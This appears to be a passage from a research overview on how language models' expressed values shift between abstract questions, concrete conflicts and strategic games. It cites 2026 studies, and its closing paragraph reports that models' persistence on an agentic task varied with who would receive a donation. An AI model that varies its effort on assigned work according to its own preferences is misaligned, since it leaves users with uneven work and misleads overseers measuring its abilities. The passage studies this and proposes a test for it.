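Preferences can also change with the kind of choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared an abstract questionnaire about ten values with forced choices in concrete conflicts. On average, 7.8 of the ten models changed a value's priority in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 expected if the changes were random and independent. Even two forced-choice tests of a model's values may therefore give different results if one is abstract and the other concrete.

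Preferences seem to affect effort in some tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that how long models persisted in an agentic task, in which they act over many steps, depended on who would receive a donation at the end. Persistence may be easier to shift than the quality of an essay. A researcher could test whether letters predict persistence by having each model rank the recipients by forced choice, with each pair shown in both orders, and then checking whether it persists longer for the recipients it ranked higher.
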